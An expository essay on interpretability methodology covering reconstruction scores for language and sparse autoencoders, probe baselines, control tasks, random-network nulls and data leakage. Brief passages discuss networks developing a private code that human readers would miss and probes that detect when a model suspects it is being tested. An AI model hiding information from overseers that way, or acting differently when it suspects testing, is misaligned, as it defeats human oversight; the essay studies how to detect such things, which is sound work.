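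The verbaliser has never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word, and without initial training it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

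The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, which gives the verbaliser a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor keeps learning from those descriptions. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

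This reward does not depend on whether a description is true, or even readable. FVE could rise in at least two ways while the descriptions became useless.

The verbaliser could score well by copying the input text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that produced the activation, so it could recompute the activation from that text. A reader would then learn nothing from the description beyond the prompt itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find some verbatim quotation, but complete copying isn't possible in their setup because the descriptions run to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

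The other is a private code, in which two networks that train together might come to use word order or punctuation to carry information that a human reader would miss. Something close to this happened in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs degenerated into garbled text as FVE rose. To look for such codes in the finished autoencoders, the researchers reworded the descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. FVE fell much more when the researchers cut the description to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but both changes also remove ordinary information, so the loss isn't clear evidence of a code. I think these results are good evidence against a crude code and weaker evidence against one that survives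 translation.

To test whether descriptions get better as FVE rises, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests on autoencoders for three Claude models, in settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores generally improved over training for all three, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful mainly for comparing one autoencoder with another.

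FVE looks less useful for comparisons between models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder did best on four of the five tests, although its FVE was lower than that of both Haiku autoencoders throughout training. Differences between the underlying models may explain this, but choosing the autoencoder with the highest FVE would still have meant choosing the wrong one for most of these tests. Writing can also differ in quality at the same FVE. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the verbaliser's reward gave clearly better writing at a given FVE, but slowed training and slightly lowered scores on one group of tests.

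The verbaliser made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. A reader can check these claims against the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the topic.

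That last finding suggests why FVE is poor at detecting false claims. A wrong title from the right field still points the reconstructor towards activations about Korean history, so it may reduce the error almost as well as a true statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends held on average but often failed for individual texts, so nobody could use the reconstructor to tell which claims in a description were true.

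All of this concerns claims about the input. People mostly want a language autoencoder for its claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked against any text. It would be optimistic to assume that these claims are more reliable than claims about the input.

### Sparse autoencoders that miss the true features

A sparse autoencoder's claim is more specific. Its reconstruction is

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b,

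where the encoder computes the z's, nearly all of them zero, the decoder is the list of feature directions d, and b is a fixed offset. If a few features out of tens of thousands are enough to rebuild an activation accurately, it is tempting to conclude that they are the features the network itself uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this inference on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings relied on information about the data that isn't available for a real network. One design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features for every activation. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka,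 enforce the limit more loosely.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three had an FVE of about 0.67 and found almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, had a direction close to a true feature (a cosine similarity above 0.8) in 3 of 3,200 cases.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now had an FVE of 0.71, but they differed in what users care about, the share of true features recovered. TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%.

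Nearly all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common. This follows because rare features contribute little to FVE. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the rarer half of the features makes up less than 1% of all feature occurrences and so, roughly, less than 1% of the variance. An SAE can miss that whole half and lose almost no FVE. Many concepts that matter for safety are presumably rare in ordinary text too.

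These artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and I think the results support FVE more than they suggest. Ranking eight SAEs by FVE gave almost the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. But the FVE values themselves were still misleading. BatchTopK with 100 active features had an FVE of 0.89, though its average similarity to the true features was only 0.49. FVE may help to choose between SAEs, but a high FVE doesn't show that the chosen SAE has found the right features.

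### What SAEs with random parts can achieve

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on one in a different way. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, along with versions in which some parts were random and could not learn properly. If a score measures how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should score much better than these versions.

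They built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and stay that way. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine which activations set off a feature are random and fixed. The SAE learns only how strong the match has to be, and what the feature then adds to the reconstruction.

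The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, with about 160 active features. Sparse probing takes the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and measures its accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

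| SAE | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were about 90% accurate for fully trained SAEs and 87% for the best baseline.

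The paper's summary compares the best baseline score with the trained SAE's on each test: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table shows that these best scores don't all come from the same baseline. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but falls behind on probing. No single baseline stays close to the trained SAE on all three tests, so the result is weaker than a quick reading of the summary suggests. Even so, a good score on any one of these tests proves little.

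Calling the soft-frozen decoder "random" also understates how much it can learn. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the largest possible similarity to about 0.3. FVE fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. I find this version more persuasive than the headline version, because the directions can barely move and editing still works nearly as well.

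FVE separated fully trained SAEs from the baselines more consistently than probing or editing did, even though those tests are supposed to be closer to meaning. Across two SAE designs, three combinations of model and layer, and five baseline variants, the fully trained SAE had a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons. It scored significantly higher in 21 of the 30 on probing and in 20 on editing, though with three training runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. FVE clearly detects whether the SAE was free to fit the activations, which is unsurprising because training minimizes reconstruction error. But the artificial data showed that an SAE can fit the activations well with the wrong features.

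Another test puts the reconstruction back into the network and measures how much worse the network's next-word predictions become. This gives more weight to the parts of the activation that affect the output. On this measure too, the soft-frozen baseline came close to fully trained SAEs of an older design and sometimes beat them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between an SAE and its baselines separately for each score, rather than giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

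### Small shares of variance with large effects

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), suggests that a readout can have a low FVE without missing what matters. The lens measures average effects, here taken over a thousand prompts. Combining these with the step that turns the final layer into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

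The researchers then approximate an activation by a weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Despite the name, it isn't a subspace, since the directions can span the whole activation space. The remainder is the activation minus this approximation.

The paper gives several percentages for the share of variance in the J-space, and they are easy to mix up because they are shares of different totals.

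| What the researchers split | Share of its variance in the J-space | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | Never more than 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A concept vector | Median of 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| A probe for an unspoken step in reasoning | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The 10% is the share of the full activation that the lens directions account for beyond what an equal number of random directions do. The raw share for the lens directions must therefore be somewhat higher.

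The 6–7% refers to a much narrower quantity, the concept vector. To get this vector, the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The subtraction removes most of the activation, so neither percentage can be calculated from the other. In the swap test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers exchanged the vector for the chosen sport with the vector for another one, and counted a success if the new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers.

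The researchers rescaled every change to the same size before obtaining the 59% and 5% figures. At its natural size, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result therefore shows that a change along the J-space has far more effect than an equally large change elsewhere, but not that the J-space's 6–7% of the variance, at its usual strength, accounts for most of the effect. The difference also follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their influence on the output.

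The last row of the table is better evidence on that point. It covers questions such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", where the model has to use the concept of a spider without outputting the word. The researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split the probe into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the final answer to fit the new concept in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

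They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely dropped. These small components therefore matter much more for some tasks than for others.

A reconstruction that loses the J-space part of every activation and keeps the rest could still have an FVE of around 0.9, which most people would call excellent. Judging by these experiments, it would have lost much of what the model needs for multi-step reasoning. A reconstruction that kept only the J-space part would have an FVE of perhaps 0.1 but be far more useful to someone trying to follow that reasoning.

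The exact percentages depend on the method. The lens has directions only for concepts with one-token names, so the model may hold more of this kind of information than the J-space captures. Including any missing information would raise the share of variance, but there is no reason to expect that share to match the information's importance.

### What an FVE threshold can license

An FVE threshold can support a claim about coverage: that the features or descriptions preserve at least a given share of the variance in a given set of activations. A full statement of such a claim, with invented numbers, might be: "On 10,000 held-out activations from layer 20, taken from customer chats and rescaled to length 1, FVE (ratio of totals) is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 higher than for an SAE with a frozen decoder."

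The comparison at the end is needed because an FVE of zero is very easy to beat. Korznikov and colleagues got an FVE of 0.57 from a BatchTopK SAE with random directions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.43 from the same kind of baseline on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. With a threshold of 0.5 alone, random directions would have passed on Gemma and failed on Llama.

Coverage helps in interpreting a readout that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor looks for signs of deception with an SAE that has an FVE of 0.60 and sees none. The features miss 40% of the variance, so the null result isn't very informative. An FVE of 0.95 would be more reassuring, but the J-space takes up so little variance that the missing 5% could still contain what the auditor was looking for.

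A quick way to check whether reconstructions preserve information about a particular concept, which FVE can't show, is to train a probe for the concept on the original activations and then apply it to the reconstructions. If the probe's R² falls from 0.60 to 0.10, the reconstructions have lost most of what it relied on, regardless of their FVE. If R² stays at 0.60, the information has survived, and an SAE's user can then look for the features that carry it.

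Even that isn't enough when the readout is a description in English. The reconstructor may recover a review's positive sentiment from a remark about its style, even though the description's sentence about sentiment is wrong. FVE scores the description as a whole, so a reader who acts on one sentence needs evidence about that kind of sentence, such as results from the rewritten test inputs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for evaluation awareness.

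## Building baselines that a spurious fit would also pass

The film-review probe from the first section got 82% of reviews right, where guessing would get 50%. Guessing is the easiest alternative to rule out, but other explanations could also account for the score without the network representing sentiment. The probe might have memorised which words go with which label, or the score might come from the length of the reviews or from information that any network would pass along. To test one of these explanations, a researcher sets up a case in which that explanation holds but the claimed relation doesn't, and runs the whole procedure on it many times. The scores form a null distribution. If the real score doesn't stand out from them, the alternative explanation is enough to account for it.

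### Shuffled labels and chance

The simplest null distribution tests whether the score could be luck. The researcher keeps the activations, deals the labels out again at random, fits a new probe and scores it on held-out reviews exactly as before. Shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels. It doesn't change the number of reviews, the number of weights or the share of positive labels, so any score that remains comes from chance and the fitting procedure. After B shuffles, the Monte Carlo p-value is

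p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

We add the ones because, if the labels meant nothing, the real labelling would be just one more shuffle. Its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), the lowest p-value the test can give. Without the added ones, a researcher could report a p-value of zero after 20 shuffles.

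With B null scores, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 scores and 0.001 for 999. Shuffling labels takes little compute because it reuses the stored activations, so there is little reason to stop at 20. Null distributions that need a new network for every score take more compute, and for them this minimum often limits what the test can show.

The researcher has to refit the probe after every shuffle of the labels, because some of a probe's chance success comes from the fitting. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of probes meant to detect whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, compared two tests in simulations with no real signal. Resampling the questions without refitting the probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for shuffling the labels and refitting.

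Shuffling must also keep any groups in the data intact. Suppose 100 reviews supply 200 activations each, and a researcher divides the activations between the training and test sets without keeping each review together. The probe can then recognise a review from training and repeat its label. If the researcher shuffles all 20,000 labels individually, this shortcut no longer works in the null, so the null scores fall to about 50% and the real probe looks excellent. Shuffling labels between whole reviews, so that all activations from a review still share one label, preserves the shortcut, and the null scores rise with the real one.

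A shuffled-label baseline rules out chance as an explanation for a probe's score, but very little else. Words such as "superb" predict praise, so a probe that has learned only a list of such words will score higher than every shuffled-label baseline.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out data reveals when a probe has memorised individual examples, but not when it has memorised words that appear in both the training and test sets. For example, a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, and do well on new sentences even if the activations encoded only which word was in each position.

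In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can score by memorisation. The researcher gives each distinct word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, so every "dog" might count as a verb and every "quickly" as a determiner. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

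Suppose a linear probe gets 90% on the real task and 65% on the control task, and a probe with an extra layer gets 91% and 86%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. It can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its 91% is weaker evidence of what the activations hold.

Selectivity is not a reliable corrected score, that is, a measure of how much of the accuracy the concept itself accounts for. Wang and colleagues used control tasks for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two small language models, and two sets of their results show that selectivity can err in either direction when it is read this way.

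The control scores for short token sequences were negative, which pushed selectivity above the real score, because the training and test sets contained different sequences. Values memorised for the training sequences couldn't help on the test set, so the control score reflected how badly a probe fitted to noise does on new data instead of how much it memorised. A real R² of 0.70 and a control R² of −0.35 would give a selectivity of 1.05, which makes no sense as a share of variance, and selectivity did exceed 1 on some tasks. Memorised labels can't help the real probe under this kind of split either, so its R² needs no correction for them.

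Two grammatical measures had the opposite problem, with negative selectivity at every point in training in both models. Dependency length is the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on, and dependency depth is the number of such links between a word and the root of its sentence. The control task requires only a word's identity, which a probe can easily read from an activation. The real labels are harder to predict because the same word can be near the root of one sentence and deep inside another. If the real score is 50% and the control score is 75%, selectivity is −25 points. This shows that the control task was easier than the real one, not that the probe has memorised anything.

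Selectivity for these two measures still rose steadily as the models trained. The control scores changed very little over training on any task, so for many concepts the selectivity curve was roughly the real-score curve shifted up or down. Someone who only wants to know when a concept becomes decodable would therefore learn nearly the same thing from the real score. But both grammatical measures would fail a threshold such as "selectivity above 10 points" for a reason that has little to do with the network.

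A more direct test for memorised words keeps the real labels. The researcher finds each word's most common label in the training data and predicts that label wherever the word occurs. The accuracy of this rule measures how well a lookup table of words can do on the real task, whereas the control score measures how much the probe can memorise on a different task.

### Networks with random weights

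A network that has learned nothing still passes on a great deal of its input. Suppose every distinct word v has a random vector e_v, and the activation h for a review is the average of the vectors of its n words. If c_v is the number of times v occurs, a probe with weights w computes

w · h = (1/n) Σ c_v (w · e_v).

The probe in effect adds up one number for each word in the review. Training the probe can make that number positive for "superb" and negative for "tedious", even though the word vectors are meaningless. The layers of a random network distort this sum but generally don't erase it.

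*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers consider the correlations the easy case, because each is weak and would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. The harder case is a score far above chance but no higher than an untrained network's.

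To build a baseline for the harder case, the researcher keeps the architecture and the texts but replaces the trained weights with random ones. The researcher then records activations at the same layer and fits a probe in the same way. Repeating this B times, with new random weights each time, gives a null distribution, and the same p-value formula applies. Korznikov and colleagues similarly compared trained sparse autoencoders with partly random ones.

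*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used only 20 random copies in the sentiment experiment from the first section, where no layer of trained BERT stood out from the copies. With 20 copies, a layer can reach p < 0.05 only by beating all of them, since a single copy that matches or beats it raises the p-value to 2/21, about 0.095. A test this coarse can miss a real difference, and the upward trend in later layers suggests there may be one. A later revision of the paper uses 100 copies, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.01 and allows a layer to pass at 0.05 even if four copies match or beat it. A researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers and divides 0.05 by 12 to correct for testing several layers would need at least 239 copies.

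For parts of speech, the researchers trained one probe per layer to label the words of 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common label. A plausible reason is that most words can be labeled from their identity alone, which random networks preserve. A word such as "run" needs context, which BERT may add in the middle layers. This result matters for the method because it shows that a trained network can pass the test.

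The remaining experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a very small language model, represents where places are. A ridge probe predicted latitude and longitude from the average activation over a place name's tokens. This time the researchers compared the model with 20 copies that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, but had random weights in the layers above. In the final layers, the trained model outscored the copies by about 25 standard deviations of the copies' scores.

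The original text reports that random layers decrease R² from about 0.12 for the raw embeddings to about 0.38, which would be an increase. The later revision gives 0.45 for the embeddings, which is consistent with a decrease.

The correction also weakens the comparison as evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. If random layers damage the information, a trained layer can beat them just by damaging it less. For example, a final layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the copies' 0.38 but still be a worse source of locations than the embeddings at 0.45. To support the conclusion, a layer has to beat the embeddings' 0.45.

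The 25 standard deviations also make the improvement over the random copies look larger than it is. The text calls the improvement slight, and a slight improvement can be 25 standard deviations if the copies score almost alike. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.002 (an invented figure), the gap would be only 0.05. The copies also share one list of places, so their spread doesn't show how the gap would change with a different list. A report should therefore give the gap in R² along with the p-value, and resample the places to see how stable the gap is.

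Researchers can randomise as much or as little of the network as the rival explanation requires.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | The architecture and the texts | Any network of this design would pass on enough of the input |
| All layers above the embeddings | The trained embeddings | The embeddings already hold the concept, and the layers merely pass it on |
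| The weights of one block of layers | Everything else in the trained network | What that block learned makes no difference to the score |
| The stage of training, by using an earlier saved version | The architecture, the texts and the early training | The concept was already as decodable before later training |

### Shortcuts in the text

No comparison with these networks would reveal that a dataset's positive reviews are short. Length affects the activations of both trained and random networks, and it may well be easier to read from a trained one. The direct test is to fit a classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, here the word count, using the same labels and the same training and test split, and to compare it with the probe on the held-out reviews.

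This baseline has to be a good classifier of its kind. If very short and very long reviews are negative and the rest are positive, a linear rule based on word count would miss the pattern, and a probe could beat it using length alone. Fitting the rule as carefully as the probe, and allowing it to be non-linear, avoids this.

Shortcuts can survive in data that researchers selected to be difficult. To predict verb number, Wang and colleagues used a last-word rule, which picks the verb form that most often followed the last word before the verb in the training data. In all their sentences, one to four nouns that differed in number from the subject came between it and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Matching the verb to the nearest noun would therefore usually give the wrong form. But a rule fitted to such data can learn to predict the opposite number from the nearest noun's, which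 probably explains why the last-word rule did much better than always guessing the more common form. Researchers who assumed that the selection had removed the shortcuts would have compared the probe only with that guess, a much weaker baseline.

How much of the text the baseline should see depends on the concept. Sentiment is a property of the text, so a strong classifier that reads the whole review can match or beat any probe even if the network represents sentiment. The baseline should therefore see only the shortcut. Other concepts are facts about the model, such as whether it was trained on a passage. For these concepts, the baseline should see the whole text and be as strong as possible, because a classifier that has never had access to the model ought to fail.

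Braun deals with a concept of the second kind. To find out whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, the researcher trains a probe to separate a suspect set of questions from a reference set that the model can't have seen. The reference set is often text published after the model's training data ended, so the two sets also differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues, whose work Braun cites, found that classifiers without access to the model could tell the two sets apart in several widely used datasets of this type.

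Braun's surface-difference baseline addresses this problem. Besides running a control with random labels, the researcher builds the strongest classifier possible from differences in the text of the two sets. The researcher then measures the probe's advantage over that classifier, which Braun calls excess separability.

Results from an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues suggest how much of a score can come from surface features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset split by date. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both sets of questions came from the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.54 for questions that appeared once in training and 0.52 for those that appeared twice. Braun reads these figures as consistent with a score that mostly reflected dates. Questions seen only once or twice may also leave a weak trace in a model, so the drop doesn't exactly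 measure how much the probe relied on dates.

Where possible, it is better to construct the data so that, as Braun requires, someone who reads a question but knows nothing about the model can't tell which set it came from. The only way to guarantee this is to divide a pool of questions at random before training and include just one half in the training data. Two approximate methods are to commission a matching set or to use a part of the same corpus that developers held out of training. GSM1k, for example, is a commissioned set that matches the mathematics benchmark GSM8K on how many people solve the questions, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. Most benchmarks have no such counterpart, and Braun accepts that the method can't currently be applied to them.

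Recording activations after the model has processed both the question and the correct answer can also contaminate them, because the probe can then pick up how well the model predicted that answer. If the suspect questions are slightly easier, the probe will separate the sets even without memorisation. Even if the sets are equally difficult, the probe may only be detecting that the model scores higher on the suspect questions, which is the fact it was supposed to explain. Braun therefore requires activations recorded before the model processes the answer.

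### Subtracting a baseline that is only an estimate

Surface differences between texts are easier to decode at some layers than at others. When Braun ran comparisons on real language models, the probe accuracy attributable to surface differences varied across layers by as much as 29.1 points on data split by date. In six such comparisons, this variation was larger where the texts differed more (correlation 0.87). Many people would take a peak in the middle layers as a sign of something the model has learned, but it can come from the texts alone.

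In simulations where surface differences became easier to decode in later layers, a test that assumed a flat profile found contamination 72% of the time, although there was none. Instead of assuming the profile is flat, Braun estimates it from a placebo comparison whose sets are as separable overall as those in the real comparison, then subtracts it from the probe's profile.

That solution worked in simulation but had a weakness on real models. The placebo profile is an estimate and changes with the random division of the data. Braun repeated the estimate on four comparisons with deliberately contaminated models. The standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, which had been computed as if the correction were exact. After Braun included this extra variation, the one result that had looked significant went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

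The same problem can affect any score with an estimated baseline subtracted from it, including selectivity. The control score depends on which random labels the control task uses. If the probe beats its control by 3 points but control scores vary by 2 points between label assignments, much of the 3-point gap could come from the choice of labels. Repeating the control with new random labels usually takes little compute, and researchers can then report the spread of control scores.

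### Two controls for position

Position in a text is a shortcut, and a study of chain-of-thought reasoning shows more than one way to control for it. In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took an activation from each position in the chain and inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer at once. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict the label from the activation for two open models and 25 tasks.

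Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting an activation's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this.

The origin control gives all activations at a given position the same random label. For example, every activation at position 40 might be labeled "recovering" and every one at position 41 "failed". A probe can solve this task only by identifying the position.

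The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. If 30% of the activations at position 40 were labeled as recovering, 30% still are, but those labels now belong to randomly chosen questions. A probe can then do no better than predict the share of recovering labels at each position.

| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 |
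|---|---|---|
| Probe on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that position can be decoded from the activations to some extent, so a probe could use it as a shortcut. But a probe that can fit arbitrary labels assigned to positions might gain little from the real success rates, which may differ only slightly between neighbouring positions. The within-position control keeps those rates, so it measures how much the shortcut helps on the actual task. Its scores of 0.55 and 0.53 show that the shortcut helps very little.

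The choice of control affects whether a weak probe passes. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524. Its selectivity was −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control, so a rule that required positive selectivity would accept the probe only with the within-position control. The disagreement matters little here because the AUROC is so close to chance level (0.5).

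Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Each question contributes only one activation per position, so activations at the same position always come from different questions. If most activations recover the answer for easy questions and few do for hard ones, a probe that only detected easy questions would beat both controls, because both remove the link between a question and its success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their probes on questions held out from training, which stops a probe from succeeding by memorising particular questions but not by learning what easy ones have in common. They also found no significant correlation between the probe's AUROC on a task and the model's accuracy on it, but this comparison across tasks doesn't show whether the probe relies on difficulty within a task.

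To test this explanation, a researcher could shuffle the labels among each question's activations, which preserves the question's success rate, and train control probes on the shuffled labels. If the control probes scored about 0.8, the real probes would mostly be detecting easy questions. A much lower control score would support the claim that the real probes detect which activations within a chain carry the answer.

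### Is a random network too easy to beat?

Beating a network with random weights may seem trivial, since nobody seriously believes that such a network understands film reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that ruling out results a random network would also produce is a low bar, but points out that a random network is only one of many possible nulls, and that different nulls answer different questions.

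How hard the random-network baseline is to beat also depends on the concept. For sentiment, trained BERT failed to beat it at any layer, because a random network preserves the words, and the words alone predict sentiment fairly well. For a concept that a reader can't get from individual words, such as whether a chess position described move by move is winning, a random network would probably score near chance, and beating it would show little. A researcher can tell which case applies from the null scores.

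A null can also be impossible to beat. One of the low-compute nulls the paper lists is to rotate the activations at random. A linear probe with a ridge penalty can rotate its weights to match without changing the predictions or the penalty, so every null score equals the observed score and the p-value is always 1. The same rotation would be a sensible null for a claim about single entries of the activation, such as that entry 1,207 responds to praise, because rotating mixes the entries together.

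A baseline is therefore suitable if it preserves the rival explanation and removes the claimed relation. Suppose the researcher tests the sentiment probe on 1,000 new reviews, gets 82% again, and compares this result with four baselines. All figures here are invented.

| Baseline | Score | Result for the probe at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shuffles of the labels | 50% on average, 54% at best | p = 1/101, about 0.01 |
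| A rule based on word count | 64% | 18 points higher |
| The most common real label for each review's most distinctive word | 71% | 11 points higher |
| 100 copies of the network with random weights | 78% on average, with six at 82% or above | p = 7/101, about 0.07 |

The probe's accuracy isn't due to chance, and it doesn't depend only on length or on one indicative word. It may still depend on many words at once, and an untrained network would preserve that information almost as well. The researcher can claim that sentiment is decodable from the activations beyond what length alone predicts, but not that decoding succeeds because of what the network learned.

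If a claim requires the probe to beat every baseline on a list, the researcher doesn't need a stricter p-value threshold for each comparison. A spurious probe must still beat the baseline that reproduces its shortcut, and adding other tests can't make that easier. A researcher who tries several baselines and reports only those the probe beats does need a stricter threshold, because each extra baseline gives a spurious probe another chance to pass.

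A list of baselines covers only the explanations that someone thought of. If most of the positive reviews were of comedies and most of the negative ones were of horror films, a probe for genre could pass all four tests in the table, if the network had learned to represent genre. To detect this, the researcher would need either a classifier given only the genre or a set of reviews in which positive and negative reviews are equally common for both genres.

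## Splitting the data and accounting for the search

Baselines show what a spurious fit would score on the same test data. They help less if the training data in effect included the test examples, or if the researcher used those examples to choose the probe. Either fault can raise the held-out score without improving the readout, and researchers can't detect it from the score alone.

### Test examples with relatives in the training data

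*PRISM* (2026) audits a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 for detecting when Qwen3-32B suspects it is being tested. The probe read activations from the model's written reasoning and had a reported accuracy of 95.1%. The auditors rebuilt the data split from the released code, though they couldn't reproduce its exact sizes. Some positive examples had entered the data twice, so 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. The code also assigned the real and hypothetical versions of each prompt to training or test independently, so 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their other version in the training data.

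Leakage like this can inflate a probe's score, but it may have had little effect here. A classifier that only counted words scored 96.5% on the rebuilt split and 96.0% after the auditors removed duplicates and kept partners together. The words "test" and "hypothetical" were among its strongest clues.

Related examples can also leak information across the split, even when they aren't copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways of detecting a language model's false answers to questions about scientists. For a Llama model, a small neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when they could fall on both sides. (A table in the same paper gives the first figure as 0.765.) For a Mistral model, letting them fall on both sides raised the probe's AUROC from 0.681 to 0.867 but a rival method's only from 0.824 to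 0.846, so the worse method ranked first. The paper's strictest audit, which changed only the split, didn't cover Mistral, so other differences may have contributed.

Tokens from one document are related too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), neighbouring positions in a long sequence had similar target values. The median R² was 0.986 when test positions were scattered among training positions, 0.970 when the two sets were separate stretches of the sequence, and 0.976 on new sequences. The unexplained share roughly doubled with the stricter splits, from 0.014 to 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. For one type of sequence, R² fell steadily as a parameter of the process increased, but this decline appeared only with the stricter splits.

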